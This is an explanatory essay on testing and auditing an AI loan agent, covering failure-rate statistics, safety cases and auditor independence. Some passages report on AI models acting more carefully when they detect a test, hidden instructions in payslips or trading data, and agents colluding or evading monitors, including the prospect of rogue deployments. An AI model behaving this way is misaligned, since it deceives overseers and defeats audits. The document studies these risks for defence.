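Much more testing is needed when the failure is rare and severe. In the United States, human drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

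A loan agent could also have a rare but severe failure, such as sending the bank's whole customer database to a stranger. If the bank will accept at most one such leak per million applications, it would need three million applications without a leak. At 20,000 applications a quarter, that would take more than 37 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run without failure for a time t₀. For that observer, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

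t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. So if we know only that the loan agent handled 20,000 applications without a leak, there is an even chance that it will handle the next 20,000 without one. Its chance of handling the next 80,000, about a year's work, without a leak is 20%.

A larger fleet would collect the evidence faster, as people often point out, but someone must first decide that the cars are safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers. In an email discussion that included Strigini (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), the software engineering researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to deploy at that scale in the first place. A bank would face the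 same problem if it handed all its lending to an agent to find out whether the agent was safe.

Simulation is a better reply. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the test environment is realistic and whether the procedure for judging each result is right. A bank could run its agent on a million old or invented applications. This would work well for detecting data leaks, because a simple program can check whether the agent ever tried to send a file to the wrong person. It would work poorly for checking affordability decisions, because somebody would need to supply a million correct answers.

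### Adding what the bank already knows

Assessors don't rely on testing alone, and may have good reasons to trust a system before the first test. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior confidence with test results, but the usual method requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify that much detail, and when there are few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

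*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recommends conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at or below some target". Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

For a test without failures, the worst case is simple. All the confidence in a good system sits exactly at the target rate ε, and all the doubt sits just above p, the highest rate the assessor would accept. If θ is the prior confidence, then the confidence after n clean tests is at least:

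θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the bank wants to be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of decisions are harmful, and its target was 0.01%. The number of files that officers would have to check without finding a harmful error depends heavily on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence that the agent meets its target | Clean files needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 80% | about 1,730 |
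| 90% | about 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the bottom row, a bank that is already 95% confident needs no tests. This makes the method both appealing and dangerous, so an auditor has to examine where that confidence came from.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that much of the confidence in a self-driving car's safety could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods. The loan system's 25,000-euro limit gives an auditor similar confidence that the agent won't issue larger loans, but not that it judges affordability well.

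A supplier's good record helps less than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its past projects. With no other information, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a supplier's last eight agents all met their safety targets, the expected chance that the ninth will too is 90%, provided it is similar to the others.

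### Measuring more than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a single accuracy figure misses much of what makes an agent dependable. They use twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Each robustness metric divides an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers made three kinds of change: faults such as timeouts, harmless changes to the format of data and tools, and rewordings of the instructions. If a loan agent is right on 90% of files normally and 81% when tools fail, its fault robustness is 0.9. The ratio should be read alongside the agent's accuracy, since an agent that is right half the time under both conditions also scores 1.

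Predictability is how well an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. They checked calibration, which is whether confidence matched the success rate, and discrimination, which is whether confidence was higher on successes than on failures. A loan agent that reports 70% confidence on every file and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which files an officer should check.

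They also use the Brier score, which reflects both qualities:

P = 1 − the average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A wrong decision made with 95% confidence receives a penalty of about 0.90 on that task, while one made with 60% confidence receives a penalty of 0.36.

For safety, a language model reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is:

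1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out and treat any drop in it as a breach of a separate hard limit, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

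That is the right choice, but the safety score is also an average and can hide how severe the violations are. Suppose one loan agent commits a severe violation on 1% of files, and another commits a minor one on 4%. Both score 0.99. An auditor should ask for the number of violations at each level of severity.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from the airline service desk and from GAIA, a set of 165 general questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA.

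Most models handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. The newest models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation. Stronger models have come out since May, so a bank should run these tests on its own agent rather than rely on these results.

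Researchers disagree about whether a failure rate like the one in the 3/n calculation makes sense for agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that it doesn't transfer directly, because people haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, agents can meet almost any situation, and their surroundings keep changing. Xingyu Zhao thinks the traditional concepts still apply to language models and only the modelling has become harder. For a general assistant that browses the web, Rabanser and colleagues have the better case. But a loan agent does one job for one kind of customer, so a bank can define a harmful decision and sample real files, and it has little excuse for not estimating a failure rate.

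### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Newer models are much more accurate, but they still make occasional mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

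The researchers estimated how often a model answers a question correctly on a single try, and how often it gets a whole family right when it tries each of the four questions four times. One mistake in those 16 tries fails the family. These are the five best models and two others:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
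| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 85.8% in the last column. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only on some tries. Most failures were not due to a missing skill. Among the top 12 models, the failures in a family usually came from only one of its four questions.

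Errors also add up within a loan application. If an agent reads 99% of documents correctly and each application contains six, about 6% of applications will contain at least one misread document.

The kind of error matters to a bank as well. Errors in reading the images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped the models far less with pictures than with text. Many of the wrong answers were close to correct, for example off by one. An agent that reads photographed payslips could make the same kind of mistake.

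Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one of their trial models fail, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. In Xingyu Zhao's terms, their test is closer to debug testing. People working without tools also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly. A bank should find out how often its own staff misread payslips before it rejects an agent for doing so.

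### Why test results may not carry over

An agent can pass a fair test and still do badly in use because the cases it handles differ from those in the test. Suppose the loan agent makes a harmful error on 0.2% of files from salaried applicants and 3% of files from self-employed ones. In a test where 10% of the applicants are self-employed, its harmful error rate is 0.48%. If the bank then advertises to freelancers and the self-employed share rises to 40%, the rate becomes 1.32%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

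Zhao therefore argues that a system's reliability depends on who uses it and how. If the bank has measured the error rate for each group of applicants, it can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix, unless that mix includes a group that was missing from the test.

An agent may also behave differently because it is in a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. A language model can do something similar without being programmed to. Models are trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, and some write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Invented applicants with names like "John Sample" and round salaries would be an obvious clue. If a model is more careful when a task looks like a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. More tests of the same kind won't correct this,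 because they all measure the careful behaviour.

The best protection is to judge real decisions after the agent has made them. When the agent handled the 20,000 applications, nothing distinguished the 500 that officers would later check from the rest, so the agent couldn't have treated them differently. This is a strong reason to prefer a random sample of real files to a benchmark.

Some tests have to happen before launch or use dangerous situations that a bank can't create for real customers. In these cases, the bank can make test files closely resemble real applications, search the agent's reasoning for mentions of tests, and compare its behaviour on test files and similar real ones. If the agent refers 30% of the test files to an officer but only 10% of the matching real files, the test results don't describe its normal work. A model's reasoning may not mention everything that influences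 it, so finding no mention of tests is only weak evidence that the agent didn't recognise them.

### When old evidence expires

All of these results describe the agent at the time of testing. Suppose the developer releases a new model partway through the quarter, so 200 of the 500 files come from the old version and 300 from the new one. If all 500 are clean, the limit for the version the bank now uses is 3/300, or 1%, instead of 0.6%.

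Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how serious the new fault could be. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

One way to decide whether old evidence still counts is to ask whether the agent is still the same system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients. Its provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness rules and explanations. The provider says it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if it keeps its function, its requirements and the level at which it meets them.

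That definition is sensible for a regulator, but the bank still has to test the new version to know whether it meets its requirements at the same level. The legal test for a substantial modification doesn't remove that need, because a planned update may require no new conformity assessment and still change the error rate.

Different changes affect different evidence:

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What the bank should repeat |
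|---|---|---|
| New model version | Accuracy, robustness and safety results | The full tests, and a new random sample of real decisions |
| New sentence in the instructions | Results for the files it could affect, which may be hard to predict | A comparison of old and new decisions on the same files |
| New tool or document format | Fault tests, and accuracy on files that use it | Tests of that tool, including failures |
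| Different applicants | The overall error rate | A recalculation by group, and new samples for new groups |

The loan system's limit of 25,000 euros still holds under all four, as long as nobody changes that system or gives the agent another way to book loans.

To check each new version, the bank can run it and the old version on the same 2,000 past applications and have officers judge only the cases where the decisions differ. If 60 decisions differ, the officers read 60 files instead of 2,000. This shows whether the new version is better or worse on those applications, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make.

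Statisticians have also studied how evidence gathered before a system changes can be used afterwards. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended their method to cases where the assessor can justify a claim about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that uses safe operation before a change to support claims about operation after it, assuming the change was an improvement. For a language model, that assumption needs its own evidence, because an update can improve most answers while making some worse.

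The same paper describes deploying a system in stages and expanding its use as the record of safe operation grows, which limits the harm while new evidence comes in. The bank could give the new version 1,000 applications and have officers check every decision before it takes effect. If they find no harmful errors, the upper limit on the new version's harmful error rate is 0.3%, and the bank can decide whether that is low enough to give it more applications.

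## Building a safety argument that an outside auditor can test

To decide whether a 0.3% error rate is low enough, the bank has to state how much harm it will accept and what the agent is for. It can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Engineers also write them for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft.

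A safety case starts with a top claim. The writer divides it into sub-claims until each is small enough for evidence to support directly. A good safety case also lists the doubts that would defeat each link in the argument.

### A safety case for the loan agent

The bank's top claim could be that the agent is safe enough to handle personal loans of up to 25,000 euros for another quarter. The bank should define "safe enough" before it looks at any results. Suppose it decides that fewer than 1% of decisions may be harmful, and that the agent must never send one customer's data to another. The top claim then needs five sub-claims:

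- *Records*: the bank knows about every application the agent handled and every loan that was paid out as a result.
- *Decisions*: fewer than 1% of last quarter's decisions were harmful.
- *Limits*: software outside the model blocks oversized loans and letters to the wrong address.
- *Faults*: when a tool or document fails, the system stops or passes the file to a person.
- *Change*: next quarter's agent and applicants will resemble last quarter's, or the bank will test again.

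The sub-claim about decisions restates step 5 of the bank's original argument, that the agent operated safely, in a form an auditor can check. The bank also needs the limit on letters, because data leaks can be too rare for a sample of files to rule out.

The evidence about decisions might be 500 files, picked at random, in which loan officers found no harmful errors. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University describe doubts about a claim, about the evidence for it, and about the step from one to the other. An auditor could raise all of them here:

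- The claim may be false. If the bank has upheld 300 complaints about harmful decisions, the rate was at least 1.5%.
- The evidence may be wrong, because the officers may have overlooked errors.
- The evidence may be right but not support the claim. If the list of files left out one Saturday, the sample doesn't cover that day.

Doubt about whether the officers catch every harmful decision can change the conclusion, depending on how many they find. The claim allows just under 200 harmful decisions. With none found in the sample of 500, the upper limit is 120 if the officers catch every harmful decision and 150 if they catch only 80%, so the claim holds either way. If they had found one, the limit would be 190 if they catch everything but about 240 if they catch 80%, and the bank couldn't defend its claim without measuring how many errors its officers catch.

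A gap in the records can also matter little for one claim but seriously weaken another. Suppose the payment system lists three payouts that are missing from the agent's log. Even if all three loans were harmful, they would add only three to the limit of 120. But any one of them could disprove a claim that no loan bypassed the policy engine.

### What each piece of evidence contributes

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it cannot show | Who should write it |
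|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration records | The agent's account could not book a loan above 25,000 euros | Whether the agent used its permissions well | The team that runs the loan system, with the auditor testing the limit |
| Reconciled logs (the agent's log matched with independent records) | The list of applications, decisions and payouts is complete | Whether the decisions were right | The harness and the payment and application systems, with the auditor matching them |
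| Score history | Monitoring was running, and any sudden change in flagged behaviour is visible | How many decisions were harmful | Monitoring software that the agent's developers can't change |
| Replays | The policy engine applied the rules in force | Whether the rules and inputs were right | The auditor, using a separate copy of the rules |
| Explanations | The stated reason affected the refusals that the auditor tested | Whether the refusals were fair, or why the agent refused other people | The policy engine or agent, with the auditor designing the tests |
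| Outcome checks | Fewer than 1% of decisions were harmful | Very rare failures, or how a new version will behave | Loan officers who didn't handle the files and can't see the agent's decisions |
| Fault-injection tests | The system responds safely to the faults tested | How it responds to faults nobody thought of | Testers from outside the agent's team |
| Incident reports | The bank investigates the problems it finds | How many problems nobody noticed | The staff who found the problem, with the complaints team able to add cases |

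The team that built the agent should produce as little of the safety evidence as possible. The agent's log has to come from the team's own harness, so someone outside the team has to check it against other records.

Some of this evidence matters more than the rest. The bank could not estimate harmful decisions without the outcome checks. Removing the score history would take away a useful warning system but leave that estimate unchanged. An auditor faced with a very long safety case can remove each piece of evidence in turn and check which claims are still supported.

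In a fault-injection test, testers cause a fault and observe what the system does. They could run 60 old applications through a copy of the loan system in which the credit bureau always returns an empty report. Before starting, they would write down the correct response, which is to pass the file to a loan officer. If the agent approves four of the 60 loans, it has failed the test, even if its trust score stays high. The testers can also check whether the trust score falls below 60 and stops the agent, which never happened during the quarter.

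Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a low number can mean few incidents or poor detection. An auditor can check whether every upheld complaint about serious harm has a matching report. AI developers have started to publish reports of this kind. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases where its models behave in unintended ways. It came with six reports from the previous six months. The scheme is voluntary, so outsiders can't infer the number of incidents from the number of reports.

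### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and that this one was full of errors. BAE Systems' safety case left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

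Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The bank would make a similar mistake if it assumed its agent was safe because the trust score had never fallen below 60. The Ministry of Defence had also hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser, but QinetiQ hadn't properly checked BAE Systems' work.

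Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases more broadly in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. She argued that they should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also noted that little research had tested whether safety cases work.

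Defenders of safety cases have changed the method in response. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment. In the method of Goodenough and colleagues, the writers of a safety case list reasons to doubt each claim as part of the argument, and become more confident as they eliminate those doubts. They express their confidence as a count, such as seven doubts eliminated out of ten.

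That count is easy to inflate by listing doubts that are trivial to answer, so it is better to start with a list of ways the agent could cause harm. In *AGENTSAFE* (2025), Khan, Joyce and Habiba propose a register that links each of an agent's capabilities to a risk and an example of how it could go wrong. Testers then turn the examples into scenarios. In one scenario, an attacker hides an instruction for a trading agent to increase the volume of trades. For the loan agent, the register might pair the ability to read payslips with the risk that a payslip contains hidden instructions to approve a loan.

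A company can still leave out a risk that it hasn't imagined or doesn't want to discuss. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest when the company writes both the argument and the doubts. The bank could give a second team the same records and pay it to argue the opposite, that the agent harmed more than 200 applicants. The bank should also let the auditor add doubts that the bank can't delete.

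### Safety arguments at AI companies

Some AI companies now write detailed arguments about the risks from their own models and let outsiders review those arguments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of one such report by Anthropic in October 2025 and has reviewed several more since. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it also aimed to begin work on "alignment safety cases" in 2026.

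How much a reviewer can check depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A reviewer with so little access can find weak reasoning but can't check whether the facts behind it are true.

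METR reviewed another part of the same report with much more information, including a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the two claims were separate, METR could accept one and dispute the other.

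Outsiders have also tested companies' controls directly. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These tests are stronger evidence than a description of the controls because the testers were trying to make the controls fail.

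METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to what Leveson wanted, because it considers how harm could happen. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but couldn't make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become more robust quickly as the agents' abilities grew.

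OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, and explains the limits of each.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science is ready for it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. If a company reports good results on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the model to do well on those tests.

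Her objection is persuasive for claims about people losing control of future AI systems. It applies much less to the loan agent, since the bank can define a harmful loan decision and have people check real files. The bank has no similar way to check whether the model it licenses would try to undermine human control, so its safety case shouldn't claim to rule that out.

### Grading the auditor's independence

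People usually describe an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too simple for AI agents. An outside firm might use the same language model as the agent it is auditing, or rely on logs that the company could have changed. They therefore grade independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor and agent share | Who could have altered the evidence |
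|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but the same tools, safety filters or hosting | The company or its supplier, because they control the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, developer and tools | Nobody can change signed, externally checkpointed records undetected, but the supplier could have invented them at the start |
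| 3 | Someone a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Inventing records would also be detectable, because secure hardware proves which software wrote them |

The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that a single weakness is enough for someone to get an undeserved good report. A compromised auditor can approve anything, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss its mistakes, and altered records can support any account. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 overall if it ran the company's model on the agent's own reports.

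The audit firm in the loan example gets 2 for control, because the bank hired it. The firm hasn't disclosed what technology it used, so it gets at most 1 for technology. The bank's harness wrote the log, so the evidence gets 1. The overall grade is therefore at most 1.

The firm could raise its technology grade to 2 by using its own tools and, if it uses AI, a model from another developer. The bank could raise the evidence grade to 2 by signing its logs and regularly sending checkpoints to an outsider. The control grade would reach 3 only if somebody other than the bank appointed and paid the auditor. A review by the financial supervisor would qualify, but Ghanem and Al-Bander give self-assessment under Article 43 of the AI Act only a 1 for control.

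A high grade doesn't mean that the audit covered the right questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit can produce "well-attested irrelevance". Authentic records can also be incomplete. They report that a verification company found 82 web addresses for which its software might have captured only part of the content. For 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. A hash of such a record would be valid but cover only the beginning of the content.

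Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. They also want a named person, not an AI system, to sign the auditor's opinion.

### A second AI with the same blind spots

An internal audit team could use a second AI agent to check the first one's work. If both run on the same model family, a hidden instruction that fools one may fool the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander use an established model from reliability engineering to calculate how much the second agent adds. Their example is an agent that checks a company's invoices, but the arithmetic is the same for a loan agent that looks for forged payslips.

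Assume that each AI misses 10% of forgeries, and that 90% of those misses have a cause that affects both. The chance of a shared miss is then 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. The rest of the calculation needs q, the chance that one AI misses a forgery when there is no shared cause:

0.10 = 0.09 + 0.91q, so q ≈ 0.011

chance that both miss = 0.09 + 0.91q² ≈ 0.0901

If 1,000 forged payslips arrive, the loan agent misses 100. The second AI catches only about ten of those 100 (9.9%) and misses the other 90 or so. If the two AIs' mistakes were unrelated, it would catch 90 of them.

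Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of the faults it finds, since finding a problem doesn't guarantee disclosing it. The final result is:

0.6 × 9.9% ≈ 5.9%

So an internal audit using the same model family finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is based on assumptions, as nobody observed the 10%, 90% or 60% in a real audit. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the last two assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. They also left out any faults that the human auditors would find themselves, so a team that reads some of the payslips could do much better.

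The 5.9% covers only two of the four kinds of fault in the example: a hidden instruction and a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The other two are an operator rewriting the log and secret coordination between the two agents. The audit finds neither of these because it uses ordinary logs, and under the model's assumptions they are visible only in tamper-evident records.

The same model gives these results for other audits. The last column is the share surfaced of whichever kind of fault the audit is worst at finding:

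| Auditor | Technology shared with the agent | Records | Overall grade | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Same model family | Ordinary logs | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm | Same model family | Tamper-evident | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor | No AI components | Ordinary logs | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team | No AI components | From secure hardware | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm | At most a cloud service | Tamper-evident | 2 | 45.8% |
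| Outside firm | No AI components | From secure hardware | 2 | 77.3% |

These percentages also depend on assumptions, and some change substantially when the assumptions do. With a less generous assumption about the best technology grade, the internal team's 51.6% falls to 30.6%, still well above the 8.9% for an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. Under these assumptions, a company gains more from different technology and better records than from just hiring an outside firm.

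The table also shows a problem with the weakest-grade rule, because an internal team with grade 1 does better than an outside firm with grade 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and want auditors to publish all three grades, not just the lowest. The model also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would look perfect. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend publishing an auditor's false alarm rate beside its detection rate wherever someone has measured them.

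### How many opinions nine AI judges provide

A company might try to solve the problem by adding more AI reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The usual formula for the number of independent votes is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If nine judges count as only two independent votes, ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would count as only about 2.3 independent votes. The nine judges were rating AI-generated text, so the correlation might be different when judges audit agents.

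How much an extra reviewer helps also depends on why the reviewers' errors are correlated. If some forgeries fool every reviewer from a model family, adding reviewers from that family won't help catch them, but if some forgeries are just harder to detect than others, each extra reviewer still has a chance of catching them. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a comparison by Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. With the same error rate and correlation between pairs, the chance that nine reviewers all miss a fault is 4.64% under the first explanation and 0.94% under the second. Data on pairs of reviewers can't distinguish the two explanations, so a bank that wants to rely on a panel should test at least three reviewers together on files with known errors.

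People and simple programs are useful reviewers because they don't share the agent's model. A short program can compare the income on an electronic payslip with the income in the loan system, and a loan officer can read the payslip. The officer and the agent may still both misread a blurred photograph, so their errors aren't completely independent.

### What outside assessors get to see

An independent auditor can't do much without access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic brings in evaluators because it can't publish safety information that could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive.

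The public may still see little of what the evaluators find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had removed material, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the reasoning themselves, but they know how much they have to take on trust. A bank's auditor should have the same right to disclose redactions, because protecting customers' privacy justifies withholding a payslip but not hiding that something is missing.

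METR has also published a proposal on how to keep people better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Published incidents alone are a poor guide to risk because they include only those that somebody noticed, so an assessor with good access should check whether the record understates the problem. Suppose the bank's incident reports for the quarter list two customers whose income the agent badly misread, but the officers find four such errors in 500 random files. The best estimate for all 20,000 files is then 160 errors, which would mean the incident reports missed most of them.

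Assessors get the access that each company agrees to give them. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December 2026, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

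The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors would get at most 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Their other two grades would depend on the technology they use and the records they receive.

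If one of the six companies supplies the loan agent's model, the bank could use the auditor's findings as evidence about that model. The bank would still need its own evidence about the harness, the lending rules and the decisions on its customers' applications.
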